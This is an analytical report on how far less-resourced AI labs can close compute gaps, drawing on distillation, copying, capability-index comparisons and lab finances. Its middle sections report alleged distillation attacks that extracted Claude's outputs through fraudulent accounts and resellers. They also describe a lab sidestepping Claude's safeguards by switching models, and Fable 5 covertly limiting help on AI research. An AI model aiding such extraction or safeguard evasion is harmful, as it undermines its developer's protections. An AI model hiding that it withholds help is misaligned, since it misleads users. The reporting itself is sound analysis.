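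Testing at full size matters because some methods, like the transformer, save more compute at larger scales and can look unremarkable in a small test. A lab with few chips might therefore discard them. Most of the other methods tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave modest gains that were about the same at any scale and came to less than tenfold in total. The paper attributes 88% of the progress it could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and one other scale-dependent change, a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. It extrapolates that methods became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 at frontier scale, but perhaps only 20 times as efficient for a training run of 10^16 operations.

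The disadvantage for poorer labs is smaller than this suggests, because those two budgets differ by a factor of more than a million. If the advantage rises evenly over that range, a lab with ten times its rival's compute gained about 2.3 times as much from eleven years of progress. That estimate is uncertain, because the study covers nothing after 2023 and no reinforcement learning, and Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale. With a tenfold gap in compute, scale-dependent methods probably increase the leader's advantage, but not drastically.

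There is also little sign that scarcity has made poorer labs more efficient overall. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses data on 809 models released up to March 2025. In that data, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, the lowest figure among the ten major developers. It came sixth of nine when the comparison included only large models. The ranking is very rough because the figures for closed labs rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute and the study excludes reasoning models.

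The same study found large differences between models from a single lab. After adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this difference must be specialisation or measurement error. Still, with so much variation, a poorer lab will occasionally produce a model far better than expected for its budget, though doing so with every model is much harder.

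### Copying rivals' methods

A lab can skip some of the work of invention if it can find out what a rival did, and sometimes a rough idea is enough. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved predictions of protein shapes. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design released a similar system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly half as much training compute.

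Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of them, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 got similar results in January 2025 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, though the figure for o1's compute is speculative. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* puts the usual delay between a new American model and its Chinese equivalents at four to six months.

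Amodei attributed R1's quick arrival to timing. Labs were still spending so little on this kind of reinforcement learning that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any lab with a strong base model could afford that. He expected this opportunity to end as budgets rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. If he is right, a poorer lab can copy a breakthrough most easily when it is new, and will start to fall behind again once the method becomes expensive.

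Even a lab that learned all of a rival's methods on release day would have to train a new model. If that took three months, the frontier's effective compute would grow about 2.7-fold in the meantime, assuming the earlier central estimate of 50-fold growth a year. In practice, learning the methods would take longer, because the lab would have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need for research. Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that when firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%. Spillovers of this size, though useful, seem too small to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

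Knowledge also flows towards the richer labs. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and Amodei expected American labs to apply them in training runs costing billions of dollars. The leading labs, meanwhile, have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by 2023 efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through people changing employers. Some researchers leave rich labs for poorer ones, as when OpenAI staff joined the French lab Mistral, but others go the other way, and the rich labs can outbid almost anyone for them. A poorer lab that publishes its methods while its rivals hide theirs could easily give away more than it gets.

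### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's finished text, so most labs use the word for something simpler. They give the teacher many problems, collect its answers, preferably with the reasoning, and train the student to predict that text. The student gets worked solutions that it might otherwise have needed a huge amount of trial and error to find.

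DeepSeek tested this by using R1 to teach several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. The training data was about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, which is very little for a language model. The table shows the results on AIME (a hard school mathematics competition), MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four possible answers).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
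|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and R1's total parameter count is much larger than its active count. The largest student came within three points of R1 on MATH and within ten on AIME and GPQA. The smallest scored respectably on MATH, but its AIME score was just over a third of R1's, and its GPQA score was only nine points better than guessing.

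Epoch AI estimates that distillation let these students reach their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than usual, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. This gap suggests that the savings depend heavily on the task, and a frontier model has to be good at many tasks. Evidence on broader abilities is limited. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. However, OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities.

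Distillation helps the poorer lab more than invention or ordinary copying does, because the leader has no stronger model to distil. But the leader can still distil its own best model into smaller ones, with full access to that model's reasoning and probabilities. By the time a poorer lab cheaply matches an earlier frontier model, the leader may therefore already be selling a cheap model of about the same quality.

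### The dispute over Claude

Most of the leading models are closed, and their owners don't want competitors to learn from them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of the exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

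The alleged volumes then grew much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven Chinese labs. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. That same month, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

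Anthropic competes with these labs and has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's AI progress, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to the February accusations, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*. Even if every number is right, the number of exchanges measures how much a lab took, not how much its models improved. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

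The labs would at least have had plenty of data. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange when it estimates how much data MiniMax collected. On that assumption, Alibaba's exchanges come to 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen student models. Not all of this would have been training data, since Alibaba allegedly also used Claude for help with its engineering.

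ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, took the opposite approach. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. According to AI Under Heaven, one of Zhang's reasons was that a lab that depends on distillation can keep narrowing the gap with the model it learns from but will struggle to overtake it.

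### What leaders can keep back

A distilled model can surpass the model it was trained to copy only by learning something that model didn't supply. For reasoning across many kinds of task, this typically means large-scale reinforcement learning, so a poorer lab still has to build practice environments and pay for the chips to run them. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, so a lab's index score could overstate how far it has caught up.

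The leader can also keep its best model from the general public. Anthropic has done this with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and has seen no attempts to distil them. But a model that few people can use earns less. A lab can instead sell the model with restrictions. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to learn cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, gave up because the safeguards made the results worse, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. If that account is accurate, one lab's restrictions achieve little while a comparable model is available elsewhere.

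Some restrictions target rival research directly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it stated in the documentation that the model would detect requests related to frontier AI development and limit its help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic made these limits visible but did not remove them (Willison, 2026). Such limits will matter more if AI systems take over much of the research.

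Opinions differ on whether a lab can sell a model widely and still prevent distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese users access to American models at 70–90% below official prices. Resellers record users' conversations and sell them to AI labs as a sideline. Because ordinary customers pay for this market, Uren expected it to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. The US government had in effect tried a ban by imposing export controls on Fable and Mythos, but the controls cut off nearly everyone, and the government lifted them at the end of June.

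Three months later, Anthropic reported more success than Uren had predicted. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it said early evidence suggests that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The measures mainly protect Claude's written reasoning, the most valuable material for training a student model. Anthropic says they have also meant turning away significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

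A 99% cut may still leave a determined lab with a useful amount of data. One per cent of the data Alibaba allegedly collected would be about 15 billion tokens, several times what DeepSeek needed for its Qwen students. But those students were small models learning mostly mathematics, code and science. A lab trying to match a frontier model's ability to carry out long tasks would probably need much more.

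### How much of a tenfold gap is left

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold, that inventing better methods and copying help the poorer lab much less, and that all three together probably don't close the gap. The recent record of open-weight models fits this. A tenfold gap implies a seven-month lag. To be only four months behind, the makers of these models would need to be about 2.7 times as efficient with compute as the leaders, or 5.4 times if the true gap is twentyfold.

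Two cases suggest that Epoch AI could be too pessimistic. DeepSeek matched o1 in four months with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached third place on the Artificial Analysis index three months after Epoch AI published its judgement. But DeepSeek copied a method at the stage when it took the least compute. It also reportedly owned a third to a half as many chips as the major American labs, so its overall disadvantage was much less than tenfold. Kimi K3's ranking is stronger evidence, but it comes from benchmarks, and Moonshot is one of the labs that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude on a large scale. On cybersecurity, the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months, about what a tenfold gap in compute would produce without better methods. Tang Jie of Z.ai, which made that model, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

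Better methods matter far more when the gap in compute is small. A twofold improvement, which Amodei considers medium-sized, would more than make up for OpenAI's 1.5-fold lead over Anthropic in chips at the end of 2025. When two labs are this close, a good idea can put the one with less compute ahead until the other finds or copies it.

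## How have labs with less money fared so far?

Capital alone hasn't decided which labs have the best models. Some labs with plenty of compute have produced weak models, and Anthropic has led with less compute than OpenAI or Google. But no lab with only a tenth of the leaders' compute has taken first place.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which goes back to 2023, is the most useful measure for comparing labs over the whole period. Like Ho and colleagues' scale, it estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so scores are comparable even between models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress. The margins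 of error are several points wide, so a lead of one or two points is close to a tie.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores and its estimates of the compute that went into training each model. An asterisk marks a speculative estimate.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Score | Strong rival at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10^24* | 120 | GPT-4, 126 |
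| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 121 | GPT-4, 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25* | 130 | GPT-4o, 129 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 | o1, 143 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | o1, 143 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | o1, 143 |
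| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 145 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26* | 147 | o3, 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | GPT-5.2, 154 |

### Anthropic against richer rivals

Anthropic began well behind. Claude 2 used perhaps a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored six points lower, and Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, did no better. Anthropic first took the lead in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably used slightly more training compute than GPT-4, so by then it could afford a frontier-scale training run.

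Anthropic still had much less compute overall. It spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024, while OpenAI spent $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At the end of that year, Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half as many as either OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The lead lasted about three months, until OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In 2025, each new top model from Anthropic came two to five and a half months after a rival had beaten its score. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had 1.8 times Anthropic's chips and 2.7 times its spending, which implies a lag of two to three months if effective compute grows 50-fold a year. On this index, Anthropic did slightly worse in 2025 than its compute would predict.

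Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead where it mattered, above all in coding agents. Meanwhile, OpenAI was also working on video, wearable devices, shopping agents and a social network. A lab with less compute can concentrate on one valuable use, but doing well there will add little to its score on an index that averages many benchmarks.

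In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155, above the best models that OpenAI and Google had released in 2025. OpenAI released an equally strong model the same day, and Google passed both within two weeks. Anthropic probably regained the lead in April with Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates its score at 161 (range 158 to 166) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* In June, Claude Fable 5 also scored 161, one point more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani reported that this was Anthropic's first official lead on the index since 2024. By 7 September, Anthropic and OpenAI were level again, with 53 points each on the then-current version of the Artificial Analysis index.

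Anthropic's shortage of compute affected its service more visibly than its models' scores. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts noted frequent outages and at least three occasions when Anthropic tried to free up capacity and accidentally degraded Claude Code, its coding agent. One of these problems lasted over a month.

Some accounts understate how much compute Anthropic had. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks it first of five labs for model quality but last for compute. Anthropic was third for compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of its chips depends heavily on a leaked memo from OpenAI, a competitor, but even the low end of that estimate is above the high end of the estimate for xAI.

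### Rich labs with weak models

Meta shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier. Second Thoughts says that Meta has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model. This is a little harsh, because Llama 3.1 405B came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. But nine months later, Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points behind Google's best model, a gap of about ten months at the frontier's usual pace of progress.

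A lack of chips can't explain this. Meta's AI division had about 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, slightly more than Anthropic had. These included a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta said it would use for frontier models. Yet Maverick used less training compute than DeepSeek-R1. Meta also trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s, but never released it.

Meta's money helped it recover from the failure of Llama 4. A failure that bad could have ended a start-up, but Meta could pay for another attempt. In 2025 it hired heavily and spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of Scale AI, a data company. By the end of the year, its AI division had about four times as much compute as at the start. Its Muse Spark model scored 155 in April 2026, less than three points behind OpenAI's best. In early September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the Artificial Analysis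 index, five points behind the joint leaders.

xAI's problem was different. It built data centres very quickly and had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2024, less than two years after its founding. It then put far more of that compute into individual models. Grok 3 used about ten times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same month and scored three points higher. Part of the reason is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a reasoning model, while the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI tested was not. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, another huge model without reasoning, did slightly worse than Grok 3.

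xAI reached the frontier with Grok 4, which tied with OpenAI's o3 in July 2025. A month later, GPT-5 beat it by nearly three points with perhaps an eighth of the training compute. By the spring of 2026, several key staff had left and xAI's parent was renting all of its first data centre to Anthropic. Second Thoughts took this to mean that xAI had no good use for the chips. Even so, Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best model on the Artificial Analysis index at the start of September. A week later, after OpenAI had released a new model and the index had changed, none of the top six models was from xAI.

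Google led Epoch AI's index in March 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. It then slumped, and in the spring Second Thoughts called it the "most surprising failure", partly because Google's own engineers preferred Claude for coding. It recovered in the autumn.

### Labs that fell away

*Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) compares the industry in September 2025 with how it had appeared a year earlier. Google and OpenAI had been fighting for the lead, Meta and xAI had been wildcards, and Anthropic had been one of several smaller players, along with Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada. By September 2025, Anthropic had joined the leaders, and Mistral and Cohere were "persevering as national champions".

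Mistral had been fairly close. Its first large model, in February 2024, used half of GPT-4's training compute and scored five points lower. Mistral Large 2, released that July, used about as much compute as GPT-4, and an updated version scored 129 in November, roughly level with Llama 3.1 405B. But the first reasoning models had already reached 136. Mistral Medium 3 scored only 135 in May 2025, 12 points behind o3.

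Other start-ups stopped competing at the frontier. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and in March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. In June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team. Adept said that continuing to build its own general-purpose models would have required it to focus heavily on fundraising. In August, Google hired both founders of Character.AI, which then planned to make more use of other companies' models.

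Inflection is an especially difficult case for the idea that efficient methods can make up for a lack of money. If its claim was accurate, it had roughly the efficiency advantage a lab needs to overcome a 2.5-fold compute gap. But GPT-4 was a year old by then, and matching the next, larger generation of models would have cost far more.

### Chinese labs under chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud companies abroad, and China is building up its own chip industry. But these options have so far given Chinese labs much less compute than the leading American labs have.

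DeepSeek came closest to the frontier with R1 in January 2025. R1's score falls between those of OpenAI's o1-preview, released four months earlier, and the full o1, released one month earlier. Epoch AI roughly estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute (4 × 10^24 operations against 4 × 10^25), assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the additional reinforcement learning took little compute. Epoch AI also warns that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

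DeepSeek didn't keep that position. Its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, scored 146, just below o3's score from seven and a half months earlier. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested its successor, V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. By September, an updated V4 Pro ranked only fifth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, with 36 points.

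DeepSeek's V3.2 used only about a quarter more training compute than V3 had a year earlier, while compute for frontier training runs typically grows fivefold a year. The main open models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai released between December 2024 and January 2026 each used less than a third of GPT-4's training compute.

These models were still far better than GPT-4. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 and came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. GPT-5 used roughly 11 times as much training compute as K2.5, though that estimate is speculative. If software progress cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, it would have cut it about threefold between the two releases. Better methods or distillation must then account for most of the remaining, nearly fourfold difference.

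In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is nearly twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking where people compare models' answers (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). It was much weaker in other areas. It scored lower on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, than an OpenAI model from seven months earlier. British and American government testers also found it significantly behind the best models at cybersecurity tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

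scaling01 shows how much the choice of index matters. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind. On a preliminary calculation of its Epoch Capabilities Index score, it was about five months behind. The Artificial Analysis index then gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which labs can readily train for. Epoch AI's index puts more emphasis on how difficult each test is and how well it separates strong models.

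### Is the lag growing?

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis.

| Comparison | Date or period | Lag | Source |
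|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models | From 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | Analysis of October 2025 | 3 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 and the frontier, Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |
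| Kimi K3 and the frontier, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures show no clear trend, and most of them aren't directly comparable. Even estimates based on the same scores can differ. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace, yet Epoch AI put the lag at four months. This is probably because scores jump when labs release new models, so the leading labs may have first reached a given score more recently than their average pace would suggest.

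Percentages are even harder to interpret. On Epoch AI's index, a gap of 8 points is only about 5% of the leader's score. Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), but a percentage that small doesn't necessarily mean near parity.

Most of these comparisons also measure how long ago the leaders had the capability that a Chinese lab has now, rather than how long that lab will need to reach the leaders' present level. scaling01 estimated the second figure by projecting when Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview's score if their trends continued. Both labs would reach it around the end of December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced the model, with an uncertainty range from under seven months to over twelve.

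Chinese labs have at least kept pace with some of their rivals. Z.ai's scores were rising by 16 points a year and Moonshot's by 14, about the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's were rising by 18, or 25 counting Mythos Preview. Epoch AI guessed in April that the overall compute gap between the US and China had not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap hadn't either. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China.

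### Did the money or the models come first?

Anthropic led once before it became rich, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, when OpenAI was spending nearly three times as much on compute. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's revenue run rate was still only about $1 billion, compared with $5.5 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's sales then grew rapidly, and in September 2025 it raised $13 billion at ten times its early 2024 valuation. Its compute spending has since grown faster than OpenAI's.

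Today's leading labs have the most capital, but that doesn't prove capital put them in the lead. Second Thoughts describes a feedback loop in which early success attracts investors, customers and staff, who make further success more likely. Investors also fund labs they expect to succeed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the leading labs are planning data centres that cost far more than their current profits. A good team may therefore attract money and build good models at about the same time, which could make the money's contribution look larger than it is.

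Choosing cases by their outcome causes the opposite error, because it makes poorer labs look more likely to succeed than they are. Someone picking a small lab in early 2024 could just as easily have chosen Mistral, Cohere, Inflection, Adept or Character.AI as Anthropic. One success out of six is a less encouraging record than Anthropic's alone, though it is not a reliable success rate, since the sample is tiny and the companies had different aims. The same problem affects the Chinese cases, because attention goes to whichever lab has just released the strongest model, which was DeepSeek in early 2025 and Moonshot in mid-2026.

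Chip controls provide a better test, because they limit a lab's compute however good its researchers are. DeepSeek and Anthropic both had a striking success with less compute than OpenAI. Anthropic was able to use its success to get many more chips, and it was leading again by 2026. DeepSeek's training compute hardly increased over the following year, and the lab went from at most four months behind to about eight. This suggests that compute affects a lab's position, as well as the reverse. But the comparison covers only two labs, which also differ in their access to investors and in how much of their research they publish.

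The size of the compute gap also matters. A threefold gap puts a lab about three and a half months behind on the central estimate, while the failure of Llama 4 left Meta about ten months behind. Bad management can easily outweigh a threefold gap, and so can a new method that a rival finds first, which is why compute has been a poor guide to the ranking of the American labs. A tenfold gap puts a lab about seven months behind, which is also the average Chinese lag since 2023. To catch up, a lab that far behind in compute needs both exceptional efficiency and a serious mistake by every leader, and since 2023 at least one leader has always been doing well.

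## How can a lab with less capital pay for frontier compute?

A lab that lacks money can earn or attract it with a good model. The model brings in customers and investors, their money pays for compute, and the compute trains the next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this loop in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said a lab that spent all its compute on training would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or sign deals for the next year's compute. If it spent all its compute on serving customers instead, it would fall behind and lose them.

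The loop can break wherever one step fails to pay for the next. Customers may leave after a weak release, or stay but spend less than the lab expected when it ordered its compute. Investors may become cautious. A supplier may run out of money and deliver the compute late. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

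### Anthropic's accounts

The table compares Anthropic's revenue with its spending on compute. The revenue figures come from Financial Express and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The compute figures for 2023 and 2024 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the 2025 figure is from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the blog thezvi. The quarterly figures are calculated from numbers in Tom's Hardware and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

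| Period | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04bn | $0.4bn | $0.09 |
| 2024 | $0.39bn | $2.5bn | $0.15 |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | $7.3bn | $0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.8bn | $1.73 |

Investors paid for nearly all of Anthropic's early compute, so a lab needs a good deal of capital before its revenue can cover the compute bill. Anthropic's revenue overtook that bill only in 2026. It did so partly because Anthropic had ordered most of its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, before it knew how fast demand would grow. The bill was therefore largely fixed, and each additional sale raised the revenue per dollar spent on compute.

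In the third quarter that capacity ran short. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill, on short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic blames the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is not much of a warning sign. (The net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is even less of one. Almost all of it reflects the rising value of notes that investors can swap for Anthropic shares.)

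By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore reached the frontier on less than $10 billion of outside money, net of what it earned. The unspent money has also mattered, because suppliers are unlikely to sign hundred-billion-dollar contracts with a customer that has no cash.

Anthropic nearly doubled its cash by selling shares in November. Anthropic (2026) reported that the sale closed on 20 November at $83 a share and raised $91.6 billion before fees, well above earlier expectations. Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Together with the $131.9 billion that Anthropic held at the end of September, that makes about $250 billion. Anthropic has raised at least $183 billion in 2026, including a $65 billion round in May, while OpenAI has raised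 at most $137 billion. Anthropic no longer has an obvious capital disadvantage against OpenAI, though it still has one against Google.

Anthropic's revenue is less secure than its cash. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include labs that train their own models on Claude's answers.

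### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases require payments until 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The annual payments are largest in the late 2020s.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
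| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. If Anthropic paid all of it between 2028 and 2031, that would add about $40 billion a year.

Anthropic would need revenue of around $160 billion a year to break even on its fixed commitments from late 2027, or about $200 billion with the additional payments. This assumes that costs stay as they were in the first half of 2026, when marketing and fees to partners that resell Claude took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, and staff and other costs ran at roughly $10 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026),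 so sales would have to double or a little more. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* similarly concludes that revenue must reach hundreds of billions a year, and warns that Anthropic could struggle if demand for its coding products is close to saturation.

Some of the contracts are more binding than others. The table lists the largest. Most of the details come from Tom's Hardware, but the figure for Google is a later one from Rijo.

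| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161bn | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| Google | About $121bn | 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
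| Microsoft | At least $45bn | 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $45bn | 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41bn | 2034 | In part |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the compute.

### OpenAI's heavier load

OpenAI has promised its suppliers more than $730 billion, including $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $138 billion to Amazon, according to the German market analysis *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). Many of these sums are upper limits. OpenAI hasn't published its contracts, and AIStockWire, a small site that tracks such deals, found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of them (*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says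 $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's compute spending target rose by over 40% between February and July.

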